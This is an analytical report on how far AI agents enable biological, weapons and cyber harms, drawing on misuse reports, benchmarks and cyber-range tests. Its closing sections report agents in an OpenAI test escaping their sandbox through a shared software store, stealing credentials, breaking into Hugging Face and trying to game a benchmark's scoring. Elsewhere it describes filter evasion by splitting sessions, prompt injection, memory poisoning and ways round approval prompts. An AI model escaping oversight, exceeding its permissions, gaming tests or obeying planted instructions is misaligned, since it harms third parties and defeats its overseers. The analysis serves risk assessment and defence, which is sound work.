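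In one case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour. The draft included the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plans. Anthropic's filters did not block it, because the application focused on weakening the virus.

In another case, a researcher spent several weeks planning work on a virus with pandemic potential and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic judged that those two models had provided limited, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The plan was at a very early stage.

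In a third case, a platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform's software sent the request to another company's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

None of this advice required an agent. The grant application needed a series of long responses, and the research plan needed a conversation that the researcher kept returning to. The platform used ordinary software to switch between models.

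Helping one trained scientist produce a research plan within a month therefore doesn't require multi-step agency, though it looks as if it does. The same is true of helping a novice who has eight weeks in a laboratory. It's uncertain how much AI advice would improve the novice's chances, but an agent would still have to tell the novice what to do and wait for the result.

These cases can't show how common such use is, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

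### Agents that do the computer work

Some biology is done entirely on a computer, where an agent can act, see the result and try again. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three such tasks. The models could write and run code and use specialist software. For comparison, 9 to 13 experts attempted each task without AI, with up to five hours per task. They had a doctorate or equivalent experience in biology and at least two years of programming experience.

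| Task | Experts' mean score | Models' mean scores |
|---|---|---|
| Design pieces of DNA that join into a longer sequence | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Disguise a sequence from the checks that DNA suppliers run | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| Write code for a laboratory robot that handles liquids | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

Every model that produced usable results beat the median expert. The range in the second row covers only four models, because three others always refused and another refused more than 90% of the time. The models did best where published methods existed and worst on the disguise task, which required a new approach.

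The experts scored low partly because of the format. They had to solve each problem by writing code, when many would normally have used a design program or worked by hand. Liu and colleagues also suspect that early feedback would have helped the experts spend their time better.

*ABC-Bench* did not include a chat-only condition, but a follow-up experiment comes closer to showing what agency adds. A person gave one of OpenAI's models the instructions for a harmless DNA assembly and photographs of a real robot. The model wrote code for the robot, and the person ran it and pasted back any error messages. All three attempts produced the correct DNA.

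With that person acting as a human relay, the model did better than it did as an agent in the simulated version of the task, where it could have tested its own code but did not always do so thoroughly. Three attempts are too few for a firm comparison, and the two set-ups differed in other ways, but the results suggest that a person can replace the agent's loop when a task involves only a few rounds of correction.

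At five minutes per round, a person could relay 50 rounds in about four hours, but 5,000 rounds would take more than 400 hours.

#### Newer tests by developers

Developers have since tested stronger models, and they distinguish helping someone make a known weapon from helping to create a new one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats the model as "High" risk in biology, meaning it might give novices meaningful help with known threats. The card does not rate it "Critical", the level at which a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole engineering cycle without people.

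The evidence for that distinction comes from two sets of tests. Astra met OpenAI's provisional threshold on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, although OpenAI counted refusals as successes and thinks two of the tests may have become too easy. It met none of the four thresholds for biological design. On one of those tests, predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble, it scored 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60.

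Agents are improving at related work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological risks, asked a version of Astra without refusal training to rebuild biological AI models from published papers. The rebuilt models reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for those rebuilt by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic reached a similar overall judgement about Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. It treats the model as possibly able to help people with basic technical training produce known weapons, but not as a substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. In an RNA design test, the model's designs beat those of at least three-quarters of 57 skilled people, and its predictions beat those of at least 90%.

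In a variation on that test that bears on the value of state, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 scored reports from eight earlier attempts by another model. Mythos 5.1's results improved on every measure, but it also had 24 hours instead of two to use its tools, and twice as much text to work with. The improvement may have come from the extra time rather than the reports, and a person could have pasted the reports into a chat anyway.

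In longer projects, experts found weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that a short test can miss: it rarely produced original ideas, gave overly optimistic plans and failed to account for how errors build up over many steps. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of its mistakes. The model's weaknesses matter more when an agent works without an expert, because nobody is there to notice a bad assumption before the next step depends on it.

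These judgements are uncertain. Anthropic said the same decision was much less clear for the earlier Mythos 5 than for previous models, and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, urges the company to develop new tests with third parties and involve more people in its trials.

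Agency probably amplifies computational design for a trained biologist who can run code and has several months. The biologist could relay the model's suggestions to the software by hand, but would lose time if the work took thousands of corrections. Nobody can say how much time without a chat-only comparison. A novice might gain more from an agent that handles the software, but would be less likely to notice that a design was wrong.

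### Physical production and automated laboratories

A finished design still has to be physically produced. In the laboratory trial, people mostly failed even with good equipment, a list of materials that included the right ones, and eight weeks to practise. An agent can't grow cells or move a test tube unless someone connects it to machines that can.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that such connections could change the picture.

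The 2026 paper treats the need for hands-on skill as one of the main historical safeguards against misuse, and warns that AI systems linked to automated laboratories might let untrusted people bypass it. The warning is an argument about what could happen rather than a measured result.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an early demonstration called BioMARS, in which AI agents plan routine cell work, turn the plan into instructions for a two-armed robot and check for mistakes. Its results were comparable to those of people working by hand. According to the same review, no published study has taken a new human pathogen from AI design to laboratory confirmation.

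Deciding which experiment to run next is also still difficult for AI. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), models designed their own experiments in simulations of real laboratories, based mostly on real data. The best model averaged below 50 out of 100. One leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, most often made the experimental error of accepting an explanation without running a test that could rule out the alternatives.

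In an automated laboratory, a robot does the physical work, and an agent can take over from the person who reads the results and sends the next instruction. It is easy to credit the agent with what the robot contributes. Someone with access to such a laboratory could send it code from a chat model, as the assistant did in the *ABC-Bench* experiment, and the robot might then provide a great deal of uplift while agency provided very little.

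Whether a harm requires multi-step agency also depends on who attempts it. For a lone novice with a few months and no automated laboratory, physical production only looks as if it requires an AI agent, because the novice has to do the work whether the advice comes from a chat model or an agent. An organised group can divide the work among people with different skills, so it may make more progress with the same advice. A state programme already has experts and may gain proportionally less, though *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that even a small improvement could matter more in absolute terms.

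If a group wanted to run hundreds of experiments in an automated laboratory in a few weeks, an AI agent could increase production by keeping the machines busy day and night. Someone would still have to get access to the laboratory, load materials and repair equipment.

### A rocket project with several coding agents

Software can be part of a conventional weapon, so an agent that writes that software builds part of the weapon. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen, GTG-87001, that was working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile programmes. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software.

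The group ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but some got through, partly because the group hid the software's purpose and divided the work among separate sessions.

The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, its members went back to Claude to ask why. The failure could have come from the software, the hardware or the launch, so it is weak evidence about the quality of Claude's code. Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service.

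The agents could write and test software in a simulation, but people had to build the rocket, launch it and report what happened. Agency therefore amplified the software development for a group that could already build rockets, lacked programmers and had months to work. Without agents, its members could have copied code and error messages between a chat and their own computers, though more slowly and with more chances for mistakes. It is unclear how much time the agents saved, because Anthropic could see little of the wider programme. Banning the accounts may not have stopped the work, since the group had already built a simulation toolkit that could run without Claude.

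Other weapons projects in the report relied on agency to different degrees. Someone in China used Claude to write a proposal of more than 200 pages for a naval defence system and to criticise each draft as a hostile reviewer, which can all be done in a conversation. A Russian buyer of military and civilian goods combined Claude with browser agents that collected prices for about 40 items per tender. A clerk could have done this, so agency amplified the work by saving labour.

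A weapon can also contain an AI agent, whether a person or an AI wrote its software. A small team in Russia, GTG-27005, used Claude Code to develop a drone swarm in which a model on board could choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. Anthropic found that the team had run tests in simulation and on real circuit boards, but reports no use in combat. An attack with one drone doesn't require an AI agent, because a person could steer the drone by remote control. An attack with hundreds at once might require one if the attacker had only a few operators and the drones had to react to one another within seconds.

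## Network intrusion: which parts change when the AI acts for itself

In a network intrusion, an attacker breaks into an organisation's computers and moves through them to reach data or gain control. The attack can happen entirely on computers, unlike a weapons project, so an agent with suitable tools could in principle carry out every step.

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, divides an intrusion into seven stages. The attacker gathers information about the target, gets in, establishes a lasting presence (persistence), obtains credentials, gains higher-level access, moves to other machines (lateral movement) and reaches the objective. Many attackers also write deceptive messages and malware beforehand.

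The table sorts this work by how much each action depends on the result of the one before.

| Work | Feedback it needs | Least agentic AI that could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Write lures and malware | Little for lures, some testing for malware | Single response or conversation |
| Gather information | Little, since most searches are independent | Repetition |
| Get in | Little for a known flaw, a lot for an unfamiliar system | Anything from repetition to an agent |
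| Keep access, gain credentials and higher-level access, move to other machines | The result of almost every action | Conversation with a human relay, or an agent |
| Copy and sort data | Some to find it, little afterwards | Repetition |

An attacker who has just entered a network doesn't know which machines it contains, which accounts work or what the defenders can see, so general security knowledge is only part of what the attacker needs. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) cites tests in which models scored about 70% on security knowledge but only 20% to 40% on multi-step attacks.

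Work that needs feedback doesn't always need an agent, though. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 30 web-hacking challenges. The agents they designed could run commands and short programs for up to 50 rounds. Using GPT-5, these agents solved 19 challenges, and their successful runs averaged about 11 steps. A person could relay 11 commands between a chat model and a computer in a few minutes. An intrusion into a large network may take hundreds or thousands of commands, and relaying those by hand would slow it down a great deal.

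### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches what each account did with Claude to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and records 13,873 observations.

Most of the 832 accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. In all, 574 (69%) developed capabilities, and 560 of those developed malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used AI for lateral movement.

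Eighty percent of the attackers misused Claude Code, which is an agent, but many of them evidently used it for work that a chat model could also do. The agent may still have saved them time on testing and fixing their code.

The 6.5% figure doesn't show how useful AI is inside a network. Some attackers probably never got into one, and others may have moved around by hand or with older tools. To measure how often attackers choose AI for lateral movement, researchers would need to know how many of the 832 had the opportunity.

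Attackers' use of AI shifted slightly towards later stages during the year. From the first half to the second, searches for valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study, concludes that attackers are applying AI deeper in their operations. It also reports that the least-skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This suggests that AI lets unskilled people attempt a wide range of work, although the count doesn't show how many techniques succeeded.

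### What the risk score measures

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact. The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and the researchers call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker.

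Part of that gap comes from how they built the score. Someone moving through a network already has a victim, which should raise the impact component, while someone who has only written malware may not have attacked anyone yet. The higher average is therefore weak evidence that using AI for lateral movement made those attackers more dangerous. Attackers who moved through networks without AI might have scored just as high on impact.

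Agentic use also appears to raise the score. The espionage group GTG-1002 received the maximum of 100 even though it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk attackers, and Guru and colleagues attribute the score to the agentic parts of its operation. If autonomy raises the score, a high score isn't independent evidence that autonomy is dangerous. The researchers checked for a similar problem with technical skill by removing it from the score, and the ranking barely changed (a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would be an identical order). Removing impact and agentic use in the same way would show how much of the 9.6-point gap remains.

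The scores did not differ detectably between attackers who used only the chat interface, only the API (which lets other software call the model) or only agentic coding tools. This comparison can't show that agency adds no risk, because attackers chose their own interfaces and at most about 166 of the 832 had never used Claude Code. Attackers can also run a model in a loop through the API, so the API group may have included agents. And if using a coding agent raises the score, equal totals would mean that coding-agent users scored lower than chat users on everything else.

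Adding the components also affects what the score can predict. If each component ran from 0 to 10, an attacker with working malware but no known victim might score 8, 8 and 0, for a total of 16 out of 30, whereas multiplying would give zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that defenders would notice such cases early, and they accept that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year, but this doesn't mean that more attacks succeeded. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may also explain part of the rise.

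They expect the most dangerous attackers to stand out by their scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it link the stages of an attack. The web-hacking experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Claude Code, with no special design, solved 19 of the 30 challenges, as many as each purpose-built design did with GPT-5. Adding a planner and an evaluator to the simplest design mainly improved its reliability, raising the number of challenges it solved in all three attempts from 12 to 16. Anthropic says free frameworks such as PentAGI also supply much of the scaffolding that GTG-1002 had to build, so scaffolding may soon do little to distinguish the most dangerous attackers from others.

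### Malware that agents rebuilt after detection

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes GTG-20006, an espionage actor whose methods and targets Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage. The actor targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

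Spies who write their own malware usually have to replace it once security companies learn to recognise it. GTG-20006 gave that job to agents, which monitored whether security products detected its malware and, if so, changed and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Agents also ran much of the phishing, while the human operator mainly refined their instructions.

In a simple model, faster detection helps much less against attackers who can rebuild their malware within an hour. If defenders take d days to recognise each version and attackers take r days to replace it, the attackers have working malware for d/(d + r) of the time. When defenders need ten days, attackers who rebuild in five days have working malware 67% of the time, and those who rebuild in an hour have it more than 99% of the time. If defenders cut their time to one day, the slower attackers have it only 17% of the time, but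 the faster ones still have it 96% of the time.

These numbers are invented, and Anthropic gives no rebuilding times. It writes that capable attackers can now outpace this kind of defence "at least in theory".

Ordinary software could check whether a security product detects a file, and a programmer could ask a chat model to help rewrite it. State espionage services have programmers and were rebuilding their malware long before they had AI agents. For a state service spying on about 20 organisations over several months, agency therefore amplified the harm by making the work faster and cheaper.

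### Data theft by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. Anthropic groups several of its suspected affiliates under the name GTG-50014. One of them breached a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It then copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which keep users logged in, covering over 40 corporate customers. This took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

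That is about one set of tokens a minute, but the rate is weak evidence of agency because the tokens came from a store of login sessions. Once an attacker can read such a store, an ordinary program can copy 2,100 records almost as easily as 21. The agents more likely saved time earlier, while working out how an unfamiliar company's systems fitted together. In another of these intrusions, the attacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

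A French-speaking operator used ten rented servers to search 1.8 million Android apps, the largest number in the case, for credentials that developers had left in them. This was one of the least agentic parts of the case, because each app went through the same steps and no result affected the next search. This pipeline and a similar one for stolen developer tokens provided the initial access for most of the operator's confirmed breaches, though agents may have helped afterwards.

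Whether a small criminal group needs AI agents to steal data from 40 companies within two days depends on how it reaches them. If the companies all use one provider, a skilled person with a chat model might break into the provider in time and copy everything with a script, so agency amplifies the harm but isn't required for it. Breaking into 40 separate networks in that time would be much harder without agents.

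### An attack that Google judged fully automated

In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) announced that agentic attacks had crossed "a significant threshold". The main evidence was exploit_agent, a system researchers found on an exposed server. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's analysts believe exploit_agent carried out the first attack with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion.

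A software update that fixes a security flaw also reveals something about the flaw. The system studied updates to widely used software, worked out which flaws they fixed, wrote exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and ran them against computers that had not yet been updated. Data on the server suggested that the victims included French media, entertainment and education websites.

People still had a part in the attack. Somebody built exploit_agent and gave it access to several models, and a configuration file had instructions for where the user should enter the necessary keys. "Fully automated" means that nobody directed the steps of the intrusion, not that the AI started the attack or chose its purpose.

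It's unclear how often the attacks worked. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google didn't disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, and that some AI-generated exploits failed. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said most attackers were still going after known, unfixed flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale".

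An AI agent's speed can matter far less than the number of attacks it can carry out. As an invented example, suppose half of the remaining vulnerable computers get a security update every seven days. An agent that attacks six hours after the update is released finds about 98% of the computers still vulnerable, while a person with a chat model who needs three days finds 74%. The agent's speed gives it only about 1.3 times as many targets per flaw. But if the agent can study 20 updates a week and the person only two, the agent can attack ten times as many flaws.

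Chat models can also increase the number of attempts, though many are useless. After a software project fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online within days. Most did not work, and Google thinks they were probably AI-generated. Publishing a model's first answer without testing it would produce this kind of result. An agent can test its code and try again, so it may produce fewer but better exploits.

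In August 2026, Google also counted 22 zero-days, which are flaws that attackers used before the software's makers knew about them. The average had been 11 a month earlier in the year and eight a month in 2025. The rise is consistent with AI helping attackers find flaws, but one month is a small sample and the total includes attacks without AI. It is also weak evidence about exploit_agent, which looked for flaws that already had fixes.

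### How much time other attackers saved

Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, have tracked several more campaigns in which attackers used agents. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reports that attackers used autonomous agents to break into systems on multiple platforms. The agents relied on standard tools, so they probably contributed by choosing and combining existing methods quickly. The agents also left distinctive traces that investigators could recognise.

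CraftedSignal's *Autonomous Agentic AI-Driven Enterprise Intrusion* (2026) summarises an earlier Unit 42 investigation, in which people directed agents through a company's systems in under ten hours. A team of human testers would typically need about two weeks. The agents were at least eight times as fast if that means 80 working hours, and more than 30 times as fast if it means two calendar weeks. The two-week figure is an estimate for a comparable job, and there is no such estimate for people using a chat model.

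ITPro reports a case from Google in which a criminal planned, built and ran a mass credential-theft campaign in less than six hours. The attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of prepared instructions for the agents. Those instructions may have taken much longer to write than the campaign took to run, but they are easy to copy, so the next attacker might not need to write them.

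### What cyber ranges show

A cyber range is a simulated network that people or agents can attack without harming anyone. Britain's AI Security Institute has built a series of them.

The Last Ones, one of the earlier ranges, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. Under the formula p^n, those results correspond to success rates of about 96.3% and 98.4% per step, so a gain of about two percentage points per step doubles the success rate for the whole attack.

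Models solved the institute's hardest range so far in even less time. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) describes a network with stronger security and no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

| Model | Attempts solved | Median time | Median cost |
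|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. If the true success rate were below about 78%, the chance of twelve successes in twelve attempts would be 5% or less.

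Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the limits the institute disclosed, several of which made the test easier than a real attack. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A configuration mistake gave the models more internal access than intended, so they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. Internet access was off, a sensible precaution after a test in July. In that test, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*.

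However, the institute considers its results a lower bound, because the models may be able to do more than this network required. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

The range had no chat-only condition, so we can't tell from it what agency added, but we can make a rough estimate. Suppose a successful run takes 2,000 commands (an invented number), and a person relays each one in 23 seconds, the median delay when contestants used a chat assistant in Tang and colleagues' hacking contest. Relaying would add about 13 hours to the 15.4 hours the model takes, for a total of a little over a day, which is easily manageable for an attacker with a week. If the person relayed everything accurately, the same model would probably get through the network without being an agent.

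#### Results from a developer's outside tester

OpenAI also had the security firm Irregular test GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate tasks and on longer attacks in which the model had to plan, adapt and recover from failures.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Separate tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
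| Separate tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |

Performance improved most on the longer attacks, as the p^n formula predicts. The comparison is imperfect because the older model already did so well on two kinds of separate task that it had little room to improve. Still, a high score on separate tasks is a poor guide to whether a model can carry out a whole attack.

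Evasion hardly improved. If evasion is the bottleneck in a well-monitored network, a model that is better at everything else may still get caught. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra failed against fully hardened targets and solved none of the challenges in the hardest category of a test on real software and devices.

That finding seems to conflict with the Zero Energy result. OpenAI gives its top cyber rating, "Critical", to a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal, or exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. The institute says its results support giving both Astra models that rating. "Hardened" probably meant different things in the two tests. Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, but a company can do that and still leave mistakes for an attacker to find. Irregular's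 hardest targets may have had very few such mistakes.

### When defenders respond

Most cyber ranges leave the network undefended. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested what happens when AI agents defend it. The attacking agents achieved between 41% and 100% of their objectives without defenders, depending on the range, and between 0% and 55% with them. On two simulated networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, the best defence reduced the attackers' success from 100% to zero.

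The defenders had large advantages in those two cases. The attackers had only 60 minutes, and some defences gave an agent full control of every machine. The defences did less well on a more realistic company network, where the attackers took three times as long and compromised 45% fewer machines but still got in. A smaller defending model detected the attack ten times faster than the stronger one but still lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence. This was partly because it failed to change stolen credentials and locked itself out. Several researchers also work for companies that sell security AI or cyber ranges, and the study predates the Astra models.

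Agency is also more useful to an attacker when defenders respond. On a network that never changes, a script could repeat a successful attack without any AI. Once defenders change passwords or disconnect machines, a fixed script soon fails, and a person copying commands from a chat model may be too slow to react. An attacker facing automated defences might therefore need an agent for a job that a patient person could do with a chat model on an unguarded network.

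Current agents may struggle to stay hidden for long enough to use that advantage. Google found that the attackers' tools left noisy traces, and Unit 42 also saw recognisable ones. Noise matters little to a criminal who wants to copy data and leave within hours, but it matters much more to a spy who hopes to read a ministry's email for a year. GTG-20006 shows that agents can also help with concealment, at least when they can use software to check whether a security product has detected their malware. It is harder for them to know whether someone on a security team has become suspicious.

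### Possible, faster or more frequent

Agency can let an attacker carry out an intrusion they otherwise couldn't, finish it faster, or try more often. The evidence for each effect is different.

The case that agency matters is weakest for making attacks possible. GTG-20006 and the groups that Unit 42 studied used agents for things that skilled people already knew how to do. Even a new attack doesn't necessarily involve agency. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI, but the attacker could have developed it through a series of chats.

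Novices are the most likely exception, because a novice with one day might need an agent to break into even a weakly defended network. In Tang and colleagues' contest, the best agent program far outscored most beginners who used the same models through an assistant. But beginners who knew a lot about AI did much better than the others, so practice with AI could replace some of what the agent provides.

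There is strong evidence that agency makes attacks faster, although nobody has measured how much faster they are than attacks using chat. Attackers finished in hours what used to take teams of people days or weeks, and at least some of the time saved must come from not having to relay each command.

The frequency of attacks may matter most. Three people who each worked for 48 hours without sleep would have 144 hours in total, enough to attack about 11 networks like Zero Energy at 13 hours of relaying per network. If the attackers had found a way around GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards, agents could attack 40 such networks at once for about $6,700, at the model's median cost.

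| Actor, aim and deadline | Main effect of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal wants one convincing lure within a day | Almost none | Only looks agentic |
| A state service wants data from one network within six months | Faster | Amplified by agency |
| A novice wants to enter one weakly defended network within a day | Possible | Probably requires agency |
| Three skilled criminals want to enter 40 separate networks within two days | More frequent | Requires agency |

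Cheap attempts can make up for a low success rate. Suppose active defenders stop 98% of an agent's attacks. If each attempt costs $168, an attacker with $10,000 can make 59 attempts and has about a 70% chance that at least one succeeds. As with phishing emails, this holds only if the first victims don't warn the others, and noisy traces make it easier for victims to give that warning.

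## Harms from agents when no one intends harm

An agent can do damage while working on a legitimate task. A developer who asks for a bug fix may lose a database, and a company testing a model's hacking skills may learn that the model has broken into another company. The substitution test works a little differently in these cases. Unlike an attacker, who would replace the agent with another way to do the harm, a user with a legitimate task would only look for another way to finish the task, so the harm would still happen only if the replacement caused it too.

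The usual replacement for an agent is a human relay, who reads the model's suggestions before acting on them. Suppose a model proposes a harmful step in a share h of tasks, and the person recognises and refuses it with probability q. The harm then happens in h(1 − q) of tasks. For a deliberate attacker, q is zero because the attacker wants the step to happen. For a user who would almost always recognise and refuse the step, q is close to one, so replacing the agent with that user nearly eliminates the harm.

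The test's clearest "requires agency" verdicts can therefore come from accidents. More staff or a later deadline can often change the verdict on a deliberate attack to "amplified", but neither would make people do damage they don't want. The verdict still depends on q, however, and people often fail to recognise a harmful step. Contestants in Tang and colleagues' hacking contest, for example, accepted nearly everything their assistant suggested.

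### Deleting the wrong data

Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of a customer who only wanted a working product. When Wang and colleagues recreated the shared database that led to this accident, models deleted the live records in about half of the sessions.

Developers routinely run commands that clear a database, because the records in development are usually only test data. Someone running commands suggested in a chat would have seen this one, but might not have known that it would reach the live site. If the model proposes the wipe in half of sessions, a professional who catches it nine times in ten would lose the data in 5% of sessions, and a beginner who catches it one time in ten would lose it in 45%. Both catch rates are guesses, because the reconstruction had no chat-only arm. On these figures, the deletion comes close to requiring an agent when the user is a professional,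 but mostly only looks as if it does when the user is a beginner.

Damage can also come from steps that look harmless one at a time. In early July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test used an internal software store so heavily that it stopped working. Someone reviewing each request would have had little reason to refuse it. A person could not have sent requests fast enough to cause the outage, but a badly written program could have, so the outage required automation more than agency. Unlike such a program, the agents used the store that way without being told to.

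### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

In prompt injection, an outsider does intend harm. The user may only have asked an agent to summarise an inbox, but one of the emails contains hidden instructions to send files elsewhere.

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* reviewed a year of attacks by the company's red team, a group authorized to attack systems to find their weaknesses. Planting instructions in outside content was the most reliable way to gain access. The testers often combined this with memory poisoning, in which the planted text gets into the agent's long-term memory, so that one successful attack influences later sessions.

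Memory can increase the number of sessions that a planted instruction affects. Suppose, as an invented example, that in each session there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a planted instruction compromises the agent. Over 100 sessions, an agent that forgets everything after each one would have 0.1 compromised sessions on average. If the instruction stays in memory and affects every later session, the average rises to about 4.9.

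Removing the tools makes a bigger difference, because a model can't send any files if the user pastes the same email into a chat. It could ask the user to send them, but most people would find that request odd. Stealing the files therefore requires tool access, though perhaps only one action. A planted instruction to praise a bad investment can work without tools, because a chat model can pass the false praise on to the reader.

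Microsoft makes a similar comparison for leaks of a system's internal instructions. Such a leak mostly embarrasses the company when it happens in a single chat response, but in an agent it can help an attacker plan the next step by revealing which tools exist and when the agent asks for permission.

Requiring a person to approve risky actions should restore some of the protection that a relay provides, but the testers exploited ways round this approval more consistently than any other weakness. They wore people down with repeated requests, or divided a harmful action into steps that each looked acceptable. In several tests, nobody had to click on anything after starting the agent.

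Skilled testers produced these findings, and Microsoft gives no success rates. Harm outside tests appears much rarer so far, as Wang and colleagues' catalogue suggested. Attackers are clearly interested, though, since an online marketplace for the agent program OpenClaw contained 336 malicious plugins, some of which posed as trading bots and stole credentials. Some of the plugins may have been ordinary malware, which can steal a password without an agent.

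Planted instructions might also spread from agent to agent. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, describes OpenAI research on instructions that work like a computer worm. Each compromised agent repeats the instructions in its output, where the next agent reads them. OpenAI has seen this only in simulations.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of agents exceeding their permitted bounds is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a given flaw and retrieve a flag, as in a capture-the-flag competition. There were 198 tasks that no model had solved, and some may have been impossible.

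OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and had switched off many of the safeguards it uses in public products so that it could measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal store that had internet access.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, an agent leaves a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file |
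| 26 May | Agents use the store to reach the internet |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity brings the store down, and OpenAI rebuilds it, which also erases the notes |
| 8 July | Agents create a new message board in the store and reach the internet again |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
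| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it connects them to the break-in |

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had seen an agent use the message board in late May, but the people who handled the July outage didn't know how significant that was. After an alert on 27 June, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

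#### Why the agents did it

The agents were trying to cheat. Within hours of setting up the new message board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and believed that the scoring program would also check how they got the flag, which OpenAI's version did not do. The agents kept going for days without improving their scores.

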